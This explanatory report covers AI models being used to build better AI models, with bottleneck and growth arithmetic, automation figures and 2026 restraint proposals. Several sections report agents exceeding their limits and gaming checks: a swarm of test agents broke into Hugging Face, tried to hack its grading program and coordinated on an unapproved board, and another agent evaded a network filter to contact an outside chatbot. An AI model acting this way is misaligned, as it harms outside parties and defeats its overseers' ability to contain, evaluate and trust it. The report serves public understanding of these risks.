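# Limiting the Use of AI to Improve AI: Agreements Between Developers and the Security of Algorithmic Insights

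## AI-assisted AI development and the knowledge behind it

AI-assisted AI development is the use of AI models to do part of the research and engineering that produces better AI models. It is now ordinary practice at frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some leaders and employees of these companies fear that the practice will advance AI faster than anyone can understand or control it. They have proposed restraint agreements, under which several developers would accept the same limit on the practice. How much time such an agreement could gain depends partly on how easily algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, spread from developers who accept the limit to those who do not.

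### From one model to the next

A new model starts as a set of ideas for improving on the old one. A researcher may suspect that a different mix of training text, or a change in how the network passes information between its layers, would give a better model for the same money. Testing every idea at full size would cost far too much, so the team trains small models with and without each change, compares them, and discards most of the ideas. The rest go into the recipe for the full-size training run.

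That run is called pretraining. Over weeks or months, thousands of specialized chips process an enormous body of text, code and images. The model predicts what comes next, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers after each error. The resulting model holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into a product. In one standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. In another, the model attempts tasks in simulated environments, such as a software project with a planted bug, and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. Testers then measure what the model can do and look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, and bad habits, such as cheating on tasks when it can. Finally, the developer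 releases the model to customers, often in stages.

These stages overlap. Developers' staff often start using a new model before the public can, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of a workshop with researchers from frontier developers, government and academia. A model can therefore be helping to build its successor before outsiders know the model exists.

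### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example of AI helping with AI development. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude, the company's own model, to work on the live problem, giving it access to the computing cluster and little more than some text. Working out its own method, Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag that was triggering the crash, reproduced the failure and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours and would have taken a person two or three days.

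Toner and colleagues sort the tasks of AI research by how hard they seem to automate, and engineering ranks as the easiest. AI helps with engineering mostly by writing code, finding faults in it, and making it run faster, while a person still decides what the code is for.

At the next level, the model runs experiments. It receives a question and a measure of success, and does the rest itself. With each new release, Anthropic asks the model to speed up a short program that trains a small AI system. A fixed set of tests checks that the faster version still gives correct results. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, but it doesn't decide whether speed is the right goal.

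The next level up is choosing experiments, and the level above that is choosing research directions. Both depend on what researchers call research taste, the ability to decide which problems deserve scarce computing power, which surprising results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The levels are not sharply separated. In one Anthropic project, a group of Claude agents (models that act on their own over many steps) worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric.

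Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then build their own. It is "full" when no human takes part. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says models cannot yet do this but may be able to in the near future, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*.

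Writers use "recursive self-improvement" loosely, for anything from coding help to fully automated AI development, and this causes much of the disagreement over restraint. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, separates weak recursion from strong in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. Recursion is weak when a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when iron tools helped smiths make more iron. It is strong when the technology plans and develops its successor on its own. Ball thinks weak recursion is a normal and valuable part of industrial history and nobody should ban it. He also wants laws that keep humans in control of AI development in practice, not just in name.

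A limit on strong recursion alone would affect almost nothing developers do today, while a limit on weak recursion would interrupt their daily work. But the boundary between the two is blurry. For example, an engineer who approves a model's code without reading it is still involved, but only formally.

### Compute, data, algorithms

AI progress depends on three main inputs: compute (the processing power of the chips that train and run models), data (what the models learn from), and algorithms (the methods that turn compute and data into ability). Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, so researchers use the term "effective compute" for computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the computation, the developer's effective compute doubles with the same chips.

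AI models can help with all three. They filter training data and grade answers at a scale human staff could not match, and one employee of a frontier developer told Toner and colleagues that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments. Models can also help design chips. New chips and data centers take a long time to build, but a better algorithm requires only a change in software, so AI help should feed back into AI progress fastest through algorithms. Compute still limits that progress, because both experiments and the AI agents that run them need chips. This is one reason Hyperdimensional describes the present loop as bounded by the capital that developers can raise.

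A rival who wants to catch up by theft can steal two different things. One is the finished model, which is made up of learned numbers called weights. RAND, an American research organization, defines weights as all the learnable parameters that training produces. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it and has the necessary hardware can run the model at once and adapt it without doing any research.

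The other is the algorithmic insight that went into making it. An insight can be in code, a design document or a researcher's memory, and some of the most valuable are short enough to pass on in casual conversation. A thief cannot run a stolen insight, but gains what *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), calls "the capacity to build frontier AI." The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A thief who obtained that method before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every model trained afterward. The two kinds of property overlap a little, because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

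### The case for restraint

The fear of losing understanding and control starts with the routine work of review. Toner and colleagues expect that as models do more of the research, people will have fewer results they can read and less time to read them, with competitors pushing everyone to hurry. A flaw in one model could then pass into the next. Anthropic worries that the rare misbehavior of today's models might become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors.

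*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack into the program that graded them. The incident caused little damage, but it is good evidence that a developer can lose control of agents during its own tests. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because it is still an extrapolation to conclude that a model would sabotage its successor's safeguards.

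Misuse is a simpler worry. A model that can help find a cure can also help make a virus, and faster AI development brings the dangerous ability sooner without necessarily bringing the defense sooner. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, stress that fields differ. In computer security, developers can give defenders early access to a new model so that they can find and patch holes before attackers use them. In biology, Fist and Khan warn, there may be no way to develop and distribute protection in time.

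Safety work also takes time that developers in a race do not have. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four ways Amodei would use a slower pace. Developers would fix weaknesses in their monitoring and in the sealed-off environments where they test agents. They would work on alignment, which means getting models to pursue what their makers intend, and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. They would also build better tests, because capable models may evade the present ones. Amodei concedes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. The argument therefore holds only if current models are useful for studying those dangers and developers actually spend the extra time on safety.

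### The doubts

Advocates of restraint know that delay has drawbacks. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* lists faster growth, new technologies and cures among the things at stake in any slowdown. Ball also objects that a crude limit would take away the capable AI that developers rely on to monitor agents, defend their own networks and do alignment research. Fist and Khan reply that a narrow limit need not slow innovation as a whole, since talent and computing power could move from automated AI research into medicine, applied tools or defenses. That is plausible if the limit really is narrow and companies find such work worth paying for, but neither is guaranteed.

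Many critics suspect that the companies asking for rules would profit from them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an openly partisan column, charges that the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan come from a circle that Anthropic's people and backers fund. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that Anthropic's call to slow down is genuine.

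The suspicion is partly justified, although the danger can be real whatever the motive. If every leading developer slows by the same amount, their ranking tends to freeze, and whoever appoints the evaluators gains real power over the industry. But leaving development unrestricted would not keep power dispersed either. Fist and Khan point out that a company that automates its research and keeps its best models for internal use could pull far ahead of everyone else.

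The hardest doubt to answer is whether rivals would slow down too. Even leaving China aside, Giansiracusa gives a slowdown "zero chance" because he is sure that Elon Musk would never slow down. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. A government or company could also sign an agreement and then cheat. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever continues in secret while the others wait may take the lead.

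### Why leaks matter to restraint

A limit on using AI to improve AI slows only the developers who accept it. If their insights leak while the limit is in force, developers outside the agreement make progress without doing the research themselves, and the agreement ends up helping them.

Theft does harm even without an agreement, because it shortens a developer's lead, the time a rival would need to reach the developer's present capability. A lead lets a cautious developer wait. Suppose a company is eight months ahead and uses two of those months for extra safety tests. It is still six months ahead when it resumes. If a rival has meanwhile stolen a training recipe that saves it five months of work, the lead is only one month, and the next proposal to wait will face more resistance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a recipe is of little use to a thief without the compute, data and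 engineers to use it, although such a thief could still sell it to someone who has them. Leaks therefore matter most when they reach well-equipped rivals who were already close behind.

Security has an advantage over other ways of keeping a lead because it doesn't require the leader to develop AI faster. Fist and Khan want the United States to extend its lead to gain time for managing these risks. A country could do that by guarding what it knows, which would reduce the danger, or by racing ahead, which would increase it. But secrecy also keeps useful techniques from people who would do good with them. And the more tightly a developer guards its research, the harder it is for outsiders to see whether it is keeping to a limit.

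## How AI assistance speeds up AI development

A faster tool gives a developer a one-time gain because the team finishes its next model sooner. The gain is larger if the next model is itself a better tool, because that model then speeds up work on the one after it. Restraint agreements are meant to limit this feedback loop, so their value depends on how strong the loop is.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

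Suppose AI speeds up a share f of the work s times and leaves the rest alone. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − f) years for the untouched part and f/s years for the other. The whole project therefore speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 80 percent of the work on a project ten times faster, the whole project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make the project more than five times faster, because the other 20 percent of the work would still take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it. As Claude wrote more code, the people who review code became the bottleneck, and staff now have more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue.

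Such bottlenecks can ease as AI takes over more of the slow work. Anthropic has added an automated reviewer that reads every proposed code change, and it estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website. If AI does 95 percent of the work ten times faster, rather than 80 percent, the overall speed-up rises from 3.6 times to 6.9 times.

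AI can take over people's work more easily than it can make up for scarce compute. An experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week takes a week whether a person or an AI wrote the code. If a project's time is 50 percent coding, 20 percent human judgment and 30 percent waiting for experiments, AI that codes ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.8 times faster. If AI also takes over the judgment and does it ten times faster, the project becomes 2.7 times faster.

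The formula treats a project as a fixed list of tasks done one after another. Real teams run tasks in parallel, and when a task takes less effort they do more of it. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years, and nobody would have spent that long on it. Such work is useful, but it increases measured output more than it shortens the time to the next model.

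### When progress feeds itself

The bottleneck formula describes a single gain. To see whether gains build on each other, economists use a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adapts this model to AI. Tom Cunningham works at METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do.

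Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, so that A doubles when developers need only half the compute for the same result. Let R stand for research effort. In the simplest version, A grows at the rate

g = R^λ / A^β

Here λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is 0.5 and effort stays constant, a fourfold rise in A halves the growth rate. Steady progress then requires more and more research effort, as economists have observed in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

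AI adds a link from A back to R, because better algorithms produce better models, and better models do more research. Suppose that with staff and chips unchanged, a 1 percent rise in A raises research effort by θ (theta) percent. Up to a constant, R is then A^θ, and the growth rate becomes

g = A^(λθ − β)

If λθ is greater than β, growth speeds up as A rises. The same condition can be written as

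θ × (λ/β) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call the result self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds staff or chips. If λ/β is one, then each time algorithms double in efficiency, research effort has to more than double for the next doubling to come sooner. If effort rises by only half, the next doubling takes longer than the last. Progress is still faster than it would be without AI, but it slows unless the developer keeps adding people and chips.

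Fully automating AI research does not guarantee faster progress. Progress could still slow if ideas got harder to find faster than the AI researchers improved. The mathematician I. J. Good took a different view in 1965, writing that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

Faster progress does not prove that the loop of AI improving AI sustains itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, because more people work in parallel and share their methods. It counts progress as recursive self-improvement only if gains continue across a sequence of systems, each of which makes the next comparable improvement take less work or makes a larger one possible.

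A loop that passes the test today may fail it later, because θ can change. AI helps most with tasks whose results a program can check quickly, such as making code run faster on a chip. Some of these tasks have little room for improvement. If the code already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, its speed can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process and progress then stalls on the parts AI cannot improve.

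A spurt in AI progress could also be narrow, with AI becoming much better at optimizing algorithms and passing mathematical tests but not improving as fast at messy work elsewhere in the economy. This would still worry people who fear losing control of AI development, because AI needs only the abilities used in AI research to speed up its own improvement.

### Would a shortage of compute stop the loop?

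Forethought, a research organization, has published reports on a "software intelligence explosion", an acceleration driven by better algorithms with a fixed stock of chips. In one, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined past software progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, such estimates do not meet the condition for acceleration without help from AI labor. The dispute is about how much research that extra labor could do with a fixed number of chips.

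Experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10 percent, according to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This matters if AI agents multiply research labor by ten while the chips for experiments stay fixed. If every unit of labor needs its own fixed amount of compute, research effort does not rise at all, because there is no compute for the new agents' experiments. If labor and compute can partly replace each other and count equally, effort rises to about 3.2 times its original level (the square root of ten). The more easily labor can replace compute, the closer the gain gets to tenfold.

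Better research can probably replace some of the computing power used in experiments. Skilled researchers can choose more informative experiments, find bugs before a run begins and learn more from each result. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments of a given quality. But these savings help less if methods that work in small models often fail in large ones. Researchers would then have to test near full size, and the tests would need more computing power with every generation of models.

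Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, also coauthors of the Cunningham paper, tried to settle this with data on how developers responded to changes in the relative price of labor and compute. Their results were inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with training runs. A direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider this expensive and suggest instead asking managers to estimate how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

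A shortage of training compute could also slow progress. Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues indicates that many past algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. If so, AI researchers could invent excellent methods but have to wait for enough chips to benefit from them. But past researchers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year, and AI researchers with a fixed supply might look for different methods.

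The evidence therefore doesn't rule out an acceleration with a fixed stock of chips, but it makes a very fast one less likely than the number of AI researchers alone would suggest.

### How much of the work AI does and how fast it goes

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines that reach production and that its records attribute to Claude. The true share may be slightly higher, because the records have gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. This share is not the f in the bottleneck formula, because writing code takes up only part of an engineer's time and a smaller part of a researcher's.

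Anthropic has since tried to measure the whole research process with its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, AI "leads," meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 (close collaboration under human direction) or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

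An obvious weakness of the method is that Anthropic used Claude to judge Claude's own contribution. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figure the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up AI development. But the index measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done, and an AI-led task can still wait days for chips or for a supervisor.

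OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026. It said that, by its own measurements, it had developed an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. The claim does not extend to choosing what to research, since people still set the priorities.

AI can produce very large gains on single tasks. In Anthropic's recurring test of speeding up a small training program, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that the same gain should not be expected in real training. In the project on weak models supervising stronger ones, Claude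 agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers, but the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Judgment is harder to test. Anthropic selected 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, and asked Claude models to suggest a better next step. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. This sample favored the models because it included only moments when the human had gone wrong. On 127 other moments, where the human's choice had been strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. These results are much more encouraging for using AI as a second opinion than for letting it set the direction of research by itself.

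Estimates of the speedup are smaller for research as a whole. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. People do misjudge how much AI helps them; METR's study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI slowed them down. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company considered research significantly faster with AI but did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

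These numbers are compatible. Under the bottleneck formula, a tenfold speed-up on 55 percent of the work makes the whole slightly less than twice as fast. The August assessment is the most useful for judging a limit because it concerns the pace of research rather than the volume of code.

If AI were already speeding up AI development dramatically, new models should be improving faster. Amodei believes they are, and writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI helps build AI. Anthropic notes that the length of task a model can complete reliably now doubles about every four months, down from every seven months. But Fist and Khan report that Epoch AI's independent index of AI capabilities showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own figures suggested a higher trend for its latest models. An acceleration that began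 inside companies could take months to show up in public tests. More chips could also produce faster progress without any help from AI, so Amodei's claim goes beyond the public evidence.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues use such figures for a rough test of the acceleration condition. When progress is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, so the ratio is one. They measure capability with Epoch's index, which has historically risen about 4.5 points with each doubling of effective compute. To meet the condition, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points, so each point must add about 15 percent to research productivity.

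Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI did not raise productivity at all then but later multiplied it by four, as the staff poll suggests, each point added about 9 percent. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold to meet the threshold. If the true gain is less than twofold, each point added less than 5 percent. The paper concludes that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger.

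The calculation has a wide margin of error. It averages over more than a year, so it could miss a recent jump. The assumption about research effort also predates a large change. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than algorithms are improving, λ/β is below one and the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

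That compute share offers another way to check how close the loop is to sustaining itself, because a developer that spends sensibly will spend on each input roughly in proportion to what it contributes. Cunningham and colleagues cite older estimates of how far a smarter model can substitute for more copies of a weaker one. Combined with the 15 percent threshold, those estimates imply that running AI researchers would have to take between about half and all of a developer's research budget before the loop sustained itself. Developers don't publish this share, but if they did, outsiders could make this check without learning any of the techniques.

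Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. In a simple METR forecast cited by Fist and Khan, AI does over 99 percent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) gave 8 percent. These forecasts can all be right, since AI could take over nearly all the tasks while chips limited the pace of progress.

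### What a limit would leave running

If developers limited internal use, better models would add less to research effort. People would still do research and build on earlier ideas, and new chips would keep arriving. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months and that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Amodei does not want to stop this, and says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

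Better models also speed up AI development by bringing in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data to make still better models. A limit on developers' internal use of AI would not stop this feedback loop, because it depends on customers. The loop is slower than the one in which AI improves algorithms, and resistance to new data centers can slow it further. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

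Suppose, for example, that human researchers alone would triple algorithmic efficiency each year, AI help doubles their pace, and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Under a complete ban on AI help, growth in effective compute that would otherwise take a year would take about seventeen months. That delay is close to an upper bound for now, because Anthropic estimates that the speed-up from AI is less than twofold. A waiting period, which would keep only the newest model out of the work for a fixed time, would cause less delay because developers would still use older models.

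Developers could also adapt by using the chips that had run AI researchers to run experiments or train a larger model, and by hiring people with the money saved. The delay would therefore be shorter than the example suggests unless the agreement also covered compute. However, if the feedback loop grew strong enough to sustain itself, the same limit would slow progress much more, because each month of unrestricted use would also speed up progress in later months.

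## Proposals for coordinated restraint and who supports them

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organization, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose the pause if developers refused. Developers did not pause, and no government required them to. The proposed limit was based on how powerful a model was, regardless of whether people or machines had done the research behind it.

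By the end of 2026, the heads of several leading developers were calling for slower progress. Their most detailed proposal would restrict the use of new models in AI research. Some people still call for a general pause, but most of them are outside the companies.

### An option to slow down

The change began in June 2026 with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute. After presenting figures on how much of the work Claude does, they wrote that they wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that society and alignment research could keep up. The skeptical blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) reproduces the passage.

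Scientific American reported that Clark and Favaro had in mind a global mechanism loosely modeled on the agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The leading developers would all have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed down. The magazine found few other specifics. Clark and Favaro based their argument on the growing role of AI in AI research, but the pause they described would have covered all frontier development.

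Amodei came closer to proposing a limit on automated research in a policy essay the same month. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he asked the US government to require outside testing for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. A government agency would be able to block a model that failed, but developers could still automate their research.

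In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask for the tools to pace AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down, and they disagree among themselves, so the letter is poor evidence of how many people inside the industry want a slowdown.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Between July 11 and 13, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR's best explanation was that they were trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

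People who feared losing control of AI could now cite an attack on an outside company as well as forecasts and laboratory experiments. Amodei says this attack and AI's growing role in building AI convinced him that AI had to advance more slowly. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he wants every frontier developer to act as if this one had been its own.

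Concern was also growing inside the companies. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) describes two departures from Anthropic shortly before Amodei called for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and Joe Benton left the safety team, accusing AI companies of "underinvesting in safety".

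The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the year's hacks made AI safety a real problem for the public, whether the cause was uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence. The choice of remedy, however, depends heavily on the cause. If OpenAI was careless, better containment might be enough, and the rest of the industry would not need to slow down. If capable agents can escape any test environment that developers know how to build, developers need time to learn how to build better ones.

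### Agreement in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He asked frontier developers to admit embedded evaluators, who are independent experts with access like an employee's. He also asked developers and governments in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and asked those governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. He did not say how much slower progress should be, and he acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government help.

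ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes an essay in which Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, seemed the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast progress to somewhat fast progress.

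His competitors answered quickly. Altman wrote that he agreed about pacing the frontier and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right." The post committed xAI to nothing, so it does not refute Giansiracusa, who had been sure that Musk would never slow down. Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. So did Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a prominent dissenter, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

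Altman explained his position two days later in posts that Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that pacing did not mean stopping. Progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) have significant costs. He also feared that one person or company could use an extremely powerful AI to impose its views on everyone else. He thought governments were needed most for international coordination, and that companies should first do what they could on their own. He saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

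President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," as quoted by Alberto. His administration opposes it mainly because it fears China would gain from any American restraint. Trump did accept a form of self-policing on September 29, when he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, he promised never to "stifle" the technology. According to press reports, the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor and a board committee may notice when a company breaks its own rules, but they do not limit how fast it uses AI to build AI.

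### Two essays on November 30

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published eleven weeks after the first essay, sets out five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarizes them, a company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers would examine the model and could block both its release and further training inside the company. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A significantly more capable model could not help improve its successor until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Finally, models that crossed set capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching gains in safety and security.

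The speed limit, once a distant goal of global negotiation, had thus become a proposal for national law. Parekh believes no head of a frontier developer had asked for one before. Much about the proposal is still undecided. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post highly critical of Anthropic, points out that the essay names no bill text, sponsor or congressional committee for it.

The case for a speed limit had recently become stronger. METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and reported on November 5 that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. An outside estimate deserves more trust than the company's surveys of its own staff, but Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found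 most informative, so other researchers cannot check the result.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, asked developers to agree on common standards. These would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, though the limits could rise over time. They would also require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each successive capability threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control, and they want every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

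Amodei's waiting period restricts how developers make models, while OpenAI's limits restrict how capable the models may become, so a company could hand all its research to AI and still comply with OpenAI's limits until it reached the first threshold. The two proposals rest on similar reasoning, though. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed common limits on November 22. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he expects that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that monitoring might not keep up.

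The companies also disagree about who should decide. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Amodei relies on law, while OpenAI relies on an agreement between developers. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Amodei's plan is clearer about enforcement, because a government agency could block a model, but it requires Congress to pass a law.

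### What developers have done alone

Both companies have held back some of their own work. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until August 28. On September 20 an agent in another training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Reports followed that it had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

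OpenAI says the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and complains that it must make such decisions without knowing whether other developers hold themselves to comparable standards. The company also redirected engineers, and Brockman said it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

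Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that the company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

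Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and over 100 more are following. Its staff and models have found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. This is the only step the two companies have taken that directly limits the use of AI to build AI.

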